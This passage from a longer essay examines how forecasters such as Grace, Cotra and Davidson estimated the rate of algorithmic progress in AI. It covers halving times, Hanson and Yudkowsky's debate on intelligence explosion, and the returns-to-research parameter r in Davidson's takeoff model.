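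The weakest premise is that the historical rate would continue after AI systems took over the research. Grace herself doubted this because she expected superhuman AI to be more productive than human researchers and to attract more investment, and the population to be larger and technology better by then. She therefore considered past rates "not necessarily strong indicators" of later ones. All of these changes would tend to speed up progress, which would make her range too long.

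Yudkowsky's paper contains a general version of the same objection. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that a pattern observed under one policy may break down when the policy changes. Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law, arguing that transistor counts double every eighteen months because engineers do a certain amount of work in that time, so faster engineers should produce faster doublings. A mind that ran a million times as fast as a human brain would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be strange if it still needed eighteen months to design the next chip.

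Hanson distrusted this style of argument. He thought people should show that new abstractions work on familiar cases before applying them to unfamiliar ones, and he preferred to extend measured trends. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. But a trend produced by human researchers gives little guidance once the researchers change, and Grace's inference depends on extending the trend past that change.

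The inference also equates the length of an explosion with the time for a single doubling. Grace did not explain why one doubling should be enough, but a calculation in Yudkowsky's paper suggests a reason. Suppose that human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, and then the researchers start to run on computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third 4.5, and so on. These times add up to 36 months, at which point speed becomes infinite. (If the researchers speed up continuously instead of in steps, the total is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months.) Yudkowsky used the calculation to show that progress should speed up a great deal when researchers' work makes them faster. He did not intend it as a quantitative estimate, since physical limits would intervene.

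The same sum works for algorithms. If h is the halving time, and each halving of the computation required lets AI researchers work twice as fast on the same machines, the explosion takes 2h. Grace's halving times of half a year to five years then give an explosion lasting one to ten years, which is at least the right order of magnitude.

This result depends on every doubling of efficiency taking the same amount of research. Suppose instead that each one takes b times as much research as the last. The researchers are twice as fast each time but have b times as much to do, so each doubling takes b/2 times as long as the one before. For b below 2, the total is

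length of explosion = h / (1 − b/2)

When b is 1, this gives 2h, as before. The explosion takes 4h when b is 1.5 and 20h when b is 1.9. At 2, the researchers only just keep up with the growing difficulty, so every doubling takes the same time and there is no explosion. Above 2, progress slows. A forecaster who knows h but not b cannot tell whether an explosion would take two years or never happen.

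Grace's records give h but not b, because they cover outputs and not inputs. Two fields could both have doubled in efficiency every two years. In one, the number of researchers stayed constant, so every doubling took the same amount of work and b is 1. In the other, the number of researchers doubled too, so each doubling took twice as much work as the last and b is 2. Their performance graphs are identical, but after AI takes over the research, the first field has an explosion lasting about four years, while the second keeps doubling every two years. Grace had hoped that comparing effort with results across fields would show what happens when effort changes.

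Yudkowsky had asked for the same thing. He wanted a model of how chess programs improve with computing power and with the total time engineers have spent on them, not only a curve of chess ratings over time. A decade later, Davidson tried to supply this relationship by estimating his parameter r, and he presented his model as putting numbers on the factors Yudkowsky had discussed.

The survey was more informative about whether algorithms improve smoothly or in jumps. Grace was interested in this because a project that made a sudden large advance might pull ahead of its rivals and stay there. Yudkowsky asked a similar question about the early stages of an explosion, because people could worry less about a slowly improving system if growth were reliably smooth. Grace found that most improvements were incremental and formed fairly smooth curves on a scale of years. This is mildly reassuring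 about human research, but it is weaker evidence about a system near the point where k passes 1. A pile of uranium, as Yudkowsky remarked, also follows smooth physical laws, but its behaviour still changes abruptly enough to be dangerous.

### Why algorithms might keep pace with hardware

The ratio itself interested Hanson more than it did Yudkowsky, with whom he had debated online in late 2008 whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. In 2013, after seeing Grace's draft, Hanson posted *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, far outpacing almost every other useful product, and algorithms seemed to have improved at a rate "well within a factor of two" of that. Yet large companies make hardware through huge, coordinated research efforts, while Hanson pictured algorithms as the work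 of many small artisans who copy one another. He thought the similar rates must have a common cause.

His evidence included two cases in which the ratio of software gains to hardware gains was above Grace's range. Over 25 years, hardware sped up the solution of sparse linear systems (large sets of equations in which most coefficients are zero) by four orders of magnitude, and software sped it up by six. Over 30 years, hardware sped up simulations of many bodies moving under each other's gravity by seven orders of magnitude, and software sped them up by ten. Measured in orders of magnitude, the ratios are about 1.5 and 1.4.

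The coincidence may be less striking than it looked. Hanson relied on Grace's noisy splits and on examples that people had collected because progress was fast, whereas about half of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families barely improved. If most algorithms lag far behind hardware, Hanson's puzzle applies only to the heavily studied problems where algorithms have roughly kept up. The coincidence still needs an explanation for those problems, and what a forecaster should expect if hardware stops improving depends on which explanation they accept.

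Better algorithms may come from independent insight, and algorithms and hardware may both improve quickly because both are digital and lend themselves to formal reasoning. Hanson objected that many other digital technologies improve much more slowly. If this explanation is right, algorithms would continue to improve at their own pace after hardware stopped improving, and a forecaster could use a historical halving time without accounting for hardware progress.

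Software progress could also drive hardware progress. Hanson doubted that new algorithms made each generation of chips possible, but a reader of Overcoming Bias reported that chip makers depend on software to lay out circuits, prepare the patterns for printing them and find defects in images far too large for people to check. Another reader replied that existing programs could already design much smaller chips, and that the industry was waiting for physicists and chemists to find ways of making them. On either account, algorithms could keep improving after chips reached a physical limit.

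Hanson favoured the view that algorithmic progress depends on hardware. He suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but that researchers cannot explore most of them until computers are fast enough. Faster machines allow more experiments, some of which succeed. He predicted that if hardware gains slowed substantially, algorithmic gains would slow by a comparable amount. Algorithmic gains need not stop, since researchers with a fixed stock of machines can still run a fixed number of experiments each year. Those experiments could sustain the old rate unless each new improvement takes more of them to find than the last.

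In a note added on 5 June, Hanson described another way algorithms could depend on hardware. People may already know a better method but not use it on small machines, because its high overhead makes it worthwhile only on large problems. Suppose one method takes n² steps on a problem of size n and another takes 1,000n. The second method is ten times slower at a size of 100 and a hundred times faster at a size of 100,000. As computers grow and people attempt larger problems, they switch to the second method, and a record of the best available performance shows rapid algorithmic progress even though nobody has had a new idea. One reader went further and argued that "we have better algorithms now entirely because we finally need them".

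If that is the main explanation, progress would fade soon after hardware stopped growing. Problem sizes would level off, programmers would finish switching to the methods that suit those sizes, and the remaining ideas would be useless without larger machines. Measured halving times would also depend on the size of the task. The transformer's advantage over an older design grew with the size of the training run, which fits this prediction.

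Hanson's preferred explanation also had an implication that could be tested before hardware stopped improving. Single-processor speed had stalled (Yudkowsky dated the break to 2004), but manufacturers were still adding parallel processors. Improvement should therefore have slowed for algorithms that must run one step at a time and continued for parallel ones. Bixby's record for linear programming fits, since progress there stalled after 2004. Integer programming solvers kept up their pace for years after that. They may not be a counterexample, because their search is easier to divide among processors, but two cases are too few to settle the matter.

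Hanson drew two conclusions from the idea that hardware is the key. The first was that governments should subsidise hardware research over algorithm research, because the algorithms would come anyway, if slightly later. The second was that an AI was less likely to make huge gains by improving its own algorithms, because extra thinking would not give it extra machines for experiments. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be*, a later simulation, includes this constraint by making software progress depend on both cognitive labour and computing power for experiments, then letting the labour grow while the computing power stays fixed.

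Yudkowsky accepted part of the premise. He wrote that on a weak enough computer, early algorithms perform so badly that small improvements to them are not worth making, and that extra hardware raises the return on better algorithms. But he thought this could trigger an intelligence explosion. A group excited by early results might run the same system on a hundred thousand times as much computing power and push k from below 1 to above 1. The group would need only money and existing chips, so this could happen even after chips had stopped improving.

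## The halving times in the biological anchors report

Cotra's model needed a yearly rate of algorithmic progress, which the arguments of 2013 did not. Over thirty years, better algorithms might cut the computation needed to train a transformative model a thousandfold or several millionfold, depending on the rate. But Cotra opened her section on algorithmic progress, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reproduces, by noting that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She had spent less time on them than on the 2020 computation requirements, the price of computation or future spending. When she released the draft in September 2020, she wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that many input parameters "aren't pinned down well".

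There was a case for these priorities. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview about the report, Cotra told Filan (2021) that her estimate of the computation needed spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Shortening the halving time from 24 months to 16 lowers the requirement after 15 years by only about one order of magnitude. But a mistaken halving time shifts the whole distribution in one direction, while the 22 orders lie on both sides of her median.

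Cotra distinguished steady, incremental progress from breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible. A halving time describes only the incremental progress. Breakthroughs matter most if all of her anchors are far too low, a case to which she gave a 10% probability, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*.

### Six image classifiers

Cotra took her main figure, a halving time of 16 months, from Hernandez and Brown. They compared their 44-fold gain in training efficiency with Moore's law, which would have made hardware 11 times as efficient over the same seven years. That is 5.5 doublings from algorithms and 3.5 from hardware, a ratio of about 1.6. This ratio, from the first careful measurement for neural networks, was well above the 0.5 to 1 that Grace had found in older fields.

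Some of the 44-fold gain depends on how the experimenters set up the comparison. AlexNet's original training run went through its images 90 times, but it had reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62. If training had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold gain. The halving time, calculated from the first and last models alone, would then be 17 months instead of 15.

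A second choice, smoothing the training schedule, had a larger effect. Training adjusts a network in steps that shrink on a schedule. Under the usual schedule, many of the newer networks matched AlexNet on exactly the 31st pass, when the step size dropped tenfold. Hernandez and Brown's smoother schedule often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, which is one or two of the total five and a half halvings.

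Halving times varied widely by task. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 17 months for matching the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, almost the same as for their easier target. In English-to-French translation, the transformer needed 61 times less computation to match a system from three years earlier, a halving time of about six months. They also found halving times of four months for Go and 25 days for the video game Dota 2, but warned that these two figures came from single research groups over short periods.

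Cotra's main text uses only the image-recognition figure. Image recognition has the longest record and the most data points, so it was a reasonable choice for a trend she meant to extend by decades. But translation is arguably closer to the work a transformative model would do, and giving it any weight would have made the starting rate faster.

### Christiano's range of 13 to 36 months

Grace's survey was the only other systematic study Cotra knew of. Cotra decided not to examine it in detail because Grace had done most of the work before the deep learning boom and mostly on tasks outside machine learning. Grace's results were also harder to translate into the quantity Cotra wanted, the fall over time in the computation needed for a fixed task.

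The second reason holds for chess, Go and factoring, but not for integer programming and satisfiability, where the results convert directly into halving times. The first reason is sounder, but it applies equally to the integer programming record that Cotra cites in the previous paragraph.

Cotra used a summary by Christiano, one of the project's two technical advisers, rather than her own reading. She cautions that the report does not represent his views. According to her, he thought the six domains were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months, which she described as similar to the image-recognition result but slightly slower.

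She does not explain in her main text how Christiano arrived at these numbers, but Grace's figures suggest where they came from. The lower end matches integer programming, the fastest-improving field in the survey. The upper end could come from the conversion rule T/q, which gives exactly 36 months for a ratio of one half if hardware doubles every 18 months, or from the main satisfiability result of about 39 months.

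No single method produces both ends of Christiano's range. Applying the rule to all of Grace's ratios gives 18 to 36 months, while taking every halving time in the survey gives about one to 14 years. Christiano seems to have used a measured rate for the fast end and either a converted ratio or a rounded measurement for the slow end. This is a sensible way to summarise uneven data, but it leaves a good deal to judgement. Converting the ratios also depends on the version of Moore's law used. Hernandez and Brown assumed a doubling every two years, which would convert Grace's ratios to 24 to 48 months, so the slow end could have been a year longer on the same evidence.

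### Integer programming as a second route

Cotra also took evidence on classical algorithms from her main source, Hernandez and Brown. They had chosen integer programming from Grace's survey because progress there was easy to measure. Cotra cites their extended record, which she dates from 1996 to 2017, as showing a trend similar to the one in image recognition, over a longer period.

If the reconstruction of Christiano's range is right, Cotra counted the same evidence twice, because the 13 months at the fast end of his range and in Hernandez and Brown both come from Bixby's tests of commercial solvers. Those solvers were also an extreme case, since Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field with greater measured progress over that period. The agreement between the solver figure and image recognition is therefore weak evidence of what is typical.

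The longer record also mattered for judging whether the trend would last. Six classifiers over seven years are thin support for a trend that Cotra extended to 2100, and OpenAI, which published a summary of the work, declined to speculate about how far it would continue. But Hernandez and Brown suggested that progress in AI might belong to a longer trend in optimisation problems that includes chess, Go, satisfiability and operations research. They wrote that this would make decades of exponential improvement in AI algorithms more plausible, and they found their own result less surprising in light of Grace's. A forecast that the rate will last for decades therefore relies more on the classical record than an estimate of the rate in 2019 does.

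### Why Cotra lengthened the halving times

Cotra started from the halving times of 16 months and 13 to 36 months, then chose to "shade them upward" because she thought both sets of results probably overstated how fast the computation needed for a transformative model would fall.

Her first reason was that both came from narrow problems with simple benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could test whether a change reduced the compute needed to train one. Progress would have to come indirectly, through advances such as better designs for image classifiers or language models that might also help with the larger task. Grace had made a related point when she advised readers to treat her own survey's estimates as optimistic.

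How much this should lengthen a halving time depends on how well improvements transfer. Hernandez and Brown attributed most of the gain since AlexNet to fairly general techniques, such as keeping signals within a steady range as they pass through the network, adding connections that skip layers, and matching the network's size to the task. General techniques are the most likely to transfer. But Hernandez and Brown also thought such techniques might bring only small gains on tasks where progress had been slow, such as certain kinds of reasoning.

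The second reason was that a transformative model might have to solve several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and movement. Suppose two of these each take half of the training computation. If separate groups halve the computation needed for each problem every 16 months, the total also halves every 16 months. If one group has to divide its time between them, the total halves every 32 months. If one of the two stops improving, the total can never fall below half its starting value. The argument therefore justifies a longer halving time only if research effort is scarce or progress is uneven.

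There were also reasons to assume faster progress. Hernandez and Brown argued that measurements like theirs miss the progress that first makes a capability possible. Matching AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, by enlarging a 2013 game-playing network might have taken 1,000 times as much computation or more. Nobody would have run that experiment, so the gain never appears as a measured halving. They concluded that algorithmic efficiency might often improve faster before anyone has demonstrated a capability than afterwards. OpenAI compared this to a two-stage cycle in the semiconductor industry, with a costly new capability first and cheaper versions later.

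As of 2020, nobody had demonstrated a transformative model, which led Cotra to expect slower progress. On Hernandez and Brown's view, the same fact is a reason to expect faster progress, because the faster, earlier phase was still under way. Their argument considers only capabilities that researchers eventually achieved, and it partly overlaps with Cotra's separate category of breakthroughs. Still, the evidence does not settle which way to adjust, and Cotra acknowledged that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would think it more reasonable to shade downward.

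### Six halving times and six ceilings

Cotra chose a halving time for each of her six biological anchors, together with a ceiling on how far algorithms could ever improve on their 2020 level.

Three of the anchors start from a neural network somewhat larger than the human brain in computing power. For these, Cotra estimated the training computation with the formula

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

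F is the number of operations the network performs in a subjective second, the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. P is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and K and α describe how the amount of training data grows with P. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how long the network must act before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Cotra considered H her largest source of uncertainty. Her short horizons run from a second to about 17 minutes, her medium horizons extend to about 12 days, and her long horizons extend to about 32 years. Algorithmic progress reduces the whole product, so a halving could come from a network that performs fewer operations or from one that learns from less data.

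The lifetime anchor counts the brain activity of one person, and the evolution anchor counts the brain activity of all evolutionary history. The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized network but gives it only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

If algorithms improve at a constant rate, the number of years they take to reach a ceiling is the halving time multiplied by log₂ of the ceiling. The last column below applies this formula from 2020.

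| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement in 2020 | Halving time | Ceiling | Ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 2043 |
| Short horizon | 15% | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold | 2040 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 2050 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2040 |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2047 |
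| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 2053 |

The dates are approximate. Cotra gave the level that each requirement would reach by 2100 and not the year in which it would get there, and if progress tapers off gradually, it would start slowing earlier and stop later. (For the short-horizon anchor, her rounded figures imply a ceiling nearer 30-fold, which algorithms would reach in 2035.)

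Cotra gives the anchors with the largest requirements the shortest halving times and the highest ceilings, on the assumption that harder problems leave more room for improvement. The two image-recognition targets give this assumption little support, since their halving times are 16 and 17 months. Grace's satisfiability data support it better, because solving times fell more than twice as fast on hard problems as on easy ones, but Cotra had not looked at the survey that closely.

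Neither of Cotra's sources gives a ceiling on progress, so her ceilings are also judgments, and they look low beside the evidence she cites for the halving times. The image classifiers had improved 44-fold in seven years, which would use up most of a 100-fold ceiling. Integer programming solvers improved by nearly six orders of magnitude in 21 years, more than Cotra allowed any anchor over eighty years. The solvers may be a poor guide, since their problems can take exponentially long to solve and a clever shortcut can save a great deal of work. But it is hard to dismiss them as evidence about the limit while accepting them as evidence about the rate.

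The 100-fold ceiling on algorithmic progress is cautious for the lifetime anchor, the one anchor modeled on human learning. Cotra told Filan that her central estimate for the brain is 10^15 operations per second, which comes to about 10^24 operations over 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds. The anchor's 2020 requirement of 10^28 is 10,000 times as large. A 100-fold reduction would lower it to 10^26, so even in 2100 the best algorithms would need 100 times as much computation as the brain. That may be right, since people are born with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

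### The forecast without the survey

Without Grace's survey, Cotra's report would lose Christiano's range but keep the 16-month halving time for image recognition. It might also keep the 13-month figure for integer programming, since Bixby had published his results independently, but Hernandez and Brown looked at that field because Grace had. Without that figure, only the one for image recognition would remain.

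The survey's main contribution was to make slower rates look like measurements. Cotra's halving times are 24, 36 and 42 months. The first is near the middle of Christiano's range, and the second is at its slow end. Without the survey, all three would be longer than anything she cites, at 1.5 to 2.6 times the 16-month figure, and only her own adjustment would support them. She might well have chosen the same numbers anyway, because neither of her reasons for lengthening the halving times depends on Grace. The report does not show how much of the lengthening came from the range and how much from her reasons, so the survey could account for at most the whole difference between 16 months and her values.

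Without a ceiling, a 16-month halving time would give 22.5 halvings from 2020 to 2050, reducing the compute requirement by a factor of about six million. A two-year halving time would give 15 halvings and a reduction factor of about 33,000, which is 180 times smaller. But six million exceeds all of Cotra's ceilings. If those ceilings stay in place, progress at the 16-month rate reaches them between 2029 and 2042. By 2050, only the evolution anchor's requirement would be lower than in her own forecast, by a factor of three.

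The effect on dates depends on how much computation is available. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* projects that the largest training runs will grow from about 10^28.7 operations in 2030 to 10^32.4 in 2040 and 10^35.3 in 2050. The table below shows when that projection reaches Cotra's median requirement for each of the five more demanding anchors, using linear interpolation on a logarithmic scale between the published points.

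| Anchor | No algorithmic progress | Cotra's rates and ceilings | 16 months, Cotra's ceilings | 16 months, no ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2033 | 2031 | 2030 |
| Genome | 2044 | 2038 | 2035 | 2034 |
| Medium horizon | 2047 | 2038 | 2037 | 2036 |
| Long horizon | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 | 2042 |
| Evolution | 2071 | 2053 | 2053 | 2048 |

Without any algorithmic progress, the dates are between 3 and 18 years later than with Cotra's rates. Removing the shading matters much less, shifting the dates by at most three years while her ceilings stay in place and by two to five years without them. For the long-horizon and evolution anchors, removing the shading alone makes no visible difference, because at the faster rate algorithms reach the ceiling first and the date then depends on further growth in hardware and spending.

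An error in the other direction would have a similar effect. If the three anchors with two-year halving times had used 36 months, the slow end of Christiano's range, their dates would be two to four years later. So no choice between 16 and 36 months would have turned Cotra's forecast into a very different one. The survey's influence on her dates was therefore small, at least for rates as close together as these. (Language models later improved faster than any rate she considered.)

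These shifts are small partly because Epoch AI projects rapid growth in physical computation, especially before 2040. When hardware and spending grow quickly, a change in the rate of algorithmic progress moves the projected dates less than it would if investment stalled.

### Hardware and algorithms at about the same rate

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, a continuous growth rate of 28 percent in computation per dollar. Later writers often give her algorithmic assumption as a single figure of about the same size, such as the 30 percent a year in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Her six algorithmic rates, weighted by the probability she gave each anchor, average 31 percent in continuous terms. Algorithms in her model therefore improve about 1.1 times as fast as hardware on average, and between 0.7 and 1.25 times as fast for individual anchors.

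This is close to the top of Grace's range, but the agreement is probably a coincidence between two separate judgments, so it does not confirm the survey's finding. If Cotra had applied Grace's ratios to her own hardware trend, the conversion rule would have given halving times of 30 to 60 months. The anchors that carry two-thirds of the weight she gave to all six have a halving time of 24 months, which is shorter than any in that range. Nor does she derive one rate from the other in her report. She based the hardware rate on price data, choosing a value slightly faster than the trend of the 2010s and slightly slower than Moore's law, and she set the algorithmic rates by lengthening measured halving times.

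The ratio also stays at the top of Grace's range only while prices and algorithms both keep improving. According to Epoch AI, Cotra expected price improvements to level off after about six orders of magnitude, which would take until about 2070 at a constant rate. Her algorithmic ceilings average 3.2 orders of magnitude, and algorithms reach them between 2040 and 2053. Once both have stopped improving, the ratio of total algorithmic gains to total price gains, in orders of magnitude, is a little over one half, at the bottom of Grace's range.

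In Cotra's model, algorithmic progress stops first, while chips keep getting cheaper for about two more decades. Cotra set the limits on algorithmic progress separately from the hardware forecast. If hardware drives algorithmic progress, as Hanson suggested, those limits should depend on the forecast, and a reader who changed one would also have to change the other.

### Objections and the 2022 update

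The blogger nostalgebraist thought that Cotra's model mostly repackaged an assumption that Moore's law would continue. He raised algorithmic progress almost in passing. In a passage quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he noted that Cotra, who said she had spent the least time on this forecast, had based it on one paper about image classifiers. He praised her openness but complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things".

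The description is close to accurate. Besides one paper's findings on classifiers, Cotra cited only an integer programming result from the same paper and an adviser's summary of a survey she had chosen not to study. The dates above also support his concern about priorities. Cotra spent most of her effort on estimating what a transformative model would have required in 2020, yet leaving out algorithmic progress delays the long-horizon anchor by 14 years and the evolution anchor by 18.

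*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) makes a similar observation about the inputs Cotra had spent little time on, and its author was unsurprised to disagree with her estimates of them. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because Cotra gave the 2020 requirement a full probability distribution but gave quantities such as algorithmic efficiency a single fixed value.

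His point applies especially to Christiano's range of 13 to 36 months, because Cotra could have included that uncertainty in the forecast. By 2035, the two ends of the range differ by a factor of about 460 in the computation required. Because she chose a single halving time for each anchor, this spread did not affect the probabilities she reported, although readers could change the values in her spreadsheet.

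In an August 2022 update, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. Most of the change came from parts of the model other than the halving times. She now thought that AI able to automate most machine learning research would be enough to transform the world, a lower threshold than she had used before. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. At her own growth rates for prices, spending and algorithms, that correction alone brings the dates forward by a little over two years, about as much as removing the shading does for the short-horizon anchor.

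Cotra wrote that she had used a simple trend for algorithmic progress without much thought. One reader asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested about one year. Cotra proposed replacing the fixed trend with a relationship between research investment and progress, so that the rate could rise if companies spent more on research or if AI systems began to do some of it. She credited Davidson with working this out.

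Such a relationship would also change the interpretation of the original measurement. Hernandez and Brown noted that total investment in AI rose about fivefold between 2012 and 2018, and thought this increase had probably been important in sustaining the rate of algorithmic progress they observed.

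## Returns to software research in the compute-centric takeoff model

Cotra's halving times stay the same whether companies spend a billion dollars a year on AI research or a trillion. Davidson needed a rate that responds to spending, because his model covers years in which he expects investment to surge and AI systems to take over more and more of the research. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he replaced the fixed halving time with a relation between research and results. Each time cumulative research input doubles, algorithmic efficiency doubles r times:

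efficiency = constant × (cumulative input)^r

g(efficiency) = r × g(cumulative input)

Cumulative input is all the research the field has ever done, which Davidson measures in inflation-adjusted dollars. He took the relation from semi-endogenous growth theory, a branch of economics that allows for ideas becoming harder to find.

In this model, efficiency grows at a steady rate only if the research field keeps growing. Suppose cumulative research has been growing at 20 percent a year and r is 2.5, so efficiency grows at 50 percent a year. If the field then stops expanding and does the same amount of research every year, its cumulative total grows by a smaller percentage each year. After ten years, efficiency is growing at only 17 percent a year, while a forecast that assumes a fixed halving time would still have it growing at 50 percent.

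The parameter r also measures how much harder each doubling of efficiency is than the one before, which Grace's survey did not measure. In Davidson's model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, which is 1.3 times if r is 2.5 and 1.7 times if r is 1.25.

### From image classifiers to 1.25

To estimate r, Davidson divided the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research. He took the efficiency rate from Hernandez and Brown, whose halving time of 16 months in image recognition is equivalent to growth of 52 percent a year. He based the research rate on a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who had counted researchers publishing in three branches of machine learning and weighted them by the average pay of scientists in their countries. After correcting for inflation, Davidson estimated that research grew between 2012 and 2020 by 20 percent a year in computer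 vision, 36 percent in language processing and 42 percent in machine learning on graphs.

Image recognition belongs to computer vision, so r is 52/20, or 2.6, which Davidson rounded to 2.5.

He had little confidence in the research figures. The number of people listed as authors on papers may not track the number of full-time researchers, and the pay weights don't account for most newcomers within each country being young. He suspected that true growth was lower, which would make r higher.

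Another problem biases the estimate in the same direction, because the formula requires growth in cumulative research, but Besiroglu's figures are for research done each year. If yearly research had grown at 10 percent before 2012 and at 20 percent afterwards, the cumulative total would have grown at about 14 percent a year between 2012 and 2020, and r would be 3.8. However, the fivefold rise in AI investment that Hernandez and Brown noted between 2012 and 2018 is equivalent to 27 percent a year, which would lower r to 1.9.

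The choice of field matters at least as much. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in machine translation over three years. Dividing that gain by the growth in language research gives an r of nearly 4. Davidson had reason to prefer image recognition, because the translation result comes from a single pair of systems, but the data don't show that the r for image classifiers is typical.

Davidson then halved his estimate to 1.25 to stay consistent with Cotra, who had lengthened her halving times to allow for an untried task. Her typical halving time is about 30 months, roughly twice the measured 16. He added that people tend to measure progress where it is fast, so average progress across all the abilities AGI needs is probably slower. He also gave a reason to doubt the adjustment: some new methods save more computation on large training runs than on small ones.

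The adjustment is harder to justify for r than for a halving time. Suppose only half of all research on image classifiers is useful for AGI. The total amount of useful research is then half as large in every year, but it still grows at 20 percent, so r is unchanged. r falls by half only if half of the doublings in efficiency fail to carry over to AGI. Methods that cut the compute needed to train an image classifier by a factor of 16 would then cut it by only a factor of four for AGI. That could be true, but neither Cotra nor Davidson had evidence for it.

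To turn r back into a growth rate, Davidson forecast that spending on software research would grow by about 25 percent a year once investors recognised AI's potential. Multiplying that by his r of 1.25 gives 31 percent annual growth in efficiency, close to the 28 percent implied by Cotra's 30 months. He had scaled r to match her forecast, so the agreement doesn't support either number. Without rounding, r would have been 28/20, or 1.4, and the forecast growth in efficiency would have been 35 percent.

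### Hardware research

Davidson estimated r for hardware in the same way, but with much better data. The economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* had compiled decades of spending on semiconductor research, so he could calculate growth in cumulative spending directly. Computation per dollar is also exactly the quantity his model uses.

| Period | r | Growth in computation per dollar | Growth in cumulative research |
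|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 1970–2018 (both periods together) | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 2006–2022 (graphics processors only) | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

He chose 5.2 and did not adjust it. This estimate also depends on the period used, and the lowest of the four values is 40 percent below the highest. But all four are far above 1, whereas the software estimate is close enough to 1 that an error of that size would matter.

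These figures also show why r cannot be inferred from the half-to-equal ratio. With an r of 1.25 and research growing at 20 percent a year, software efficiency grows at 25 percent a year. Hardware, with an r of 5.2 and research growing at 5.4 percent, improves at 28 percent. The ratio of software to hardware growth is about 0.9, within Grace's range. Software keeps up, even though hardware research is four times as productive by Davidson's measure, because software research is growing so much faster.

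### Why r = 1 is the threshold

If AI systems do all the research on their own algorithms, using a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. In Davidson's formula, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. If r is greater than 1, that is less than twice as much, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Davidson calls this software-only acceleration a "software-only singularity" because efficiency reaches infinity in a finite time in the equations. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

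Davidson illustrates this with 1,000 AI researchers who need a year to double the field's cumulative research. If r is 1.25, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^1.25, or 2.4, and the same chips now run about 2,400 researchers. Doubling the cumulative total again takes 2,000 researcher-years, which they finish in ten months. If r is 0.8, the chips run only about 1,740 researchers after the first year, and the second doubling takes nearly fourteen months.

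The table below assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes one month.

| r | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time needed, relative to the previous doubling | Months for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 25 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 1.25 | 1.74 | 0.87 | 5.8 |
| 2.5 | 1.32 | 0.66 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 0.57 | 2.3 |

Davidson expected the first doubling of software efficiency after AGI to take about a month. He guessed that a doubling currently takes 20,000 good researchers two years, or 40,000 researcher-years, and that diminishing returns would raise this to 4 million researcher-years by the time AGI arrives. If a tenth of the chips that trained the first AGI could then run 100 million copies of it, those copies would complete the doubling in a few weeks.

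Crowding does not change the threshold much. Twice as many researchers may make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate each other's work. Davidson represents this by raising research input to a power λ below 1, and the condition for acceleration becomes r × λ > 1. But the historical ratio of 52 to 20 already measures r × λ, because human researchers duplicated work in the past too. A forecaster who assumes more crowding has to assume a higher r to fit the same history.

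Crossing the threshold also does not make takeoff sudden. As long as research gets any harder, each doubling takes more than half as long as the one before, and at an r of 1.25 it takes only 13 percent less time. Davidson therefore expected that a very fast takeoff, if one happened, would be due in significant part to a quick transition from weaker AI to AGI. Progress can also be rapid below the threshold. If r were 0.5 and the quickest doubling had taken one week, the next four would take 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks, for a 16-fold gain in 30 weeks.

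### Davidson and Yudkowsky

In the summary of his report published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson describes his approach as "IEM but with quantitative predictions", referring to Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Yudkowsky had argued that chips would improve faster if the engineers themselves ran on chips, and Davidson represented this with the hardware r and a model of how AI gradually automates research. He used the software r to represent Yudkowsky's claim that algorithms matter, and correlations between brain size, IQ and productivity to represent the claim that small gains in intelligence bring large gains in output.

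Davidson did not think Yudkowsky's arguments supported a takeoff of days or months. He considered them compatible with AI taking anywhere from one to thirty years to go from slightly useful in research to doing all of it. He found the comparison with a nuclear reactor suggestive, but wanted someone to explain which features of uranium make its transition so abrupt and whether AI shares them. His own threshold is much less abrupt, since at an r of 1.05 each doubling of efficiency takes only 3 percent less time than the last.

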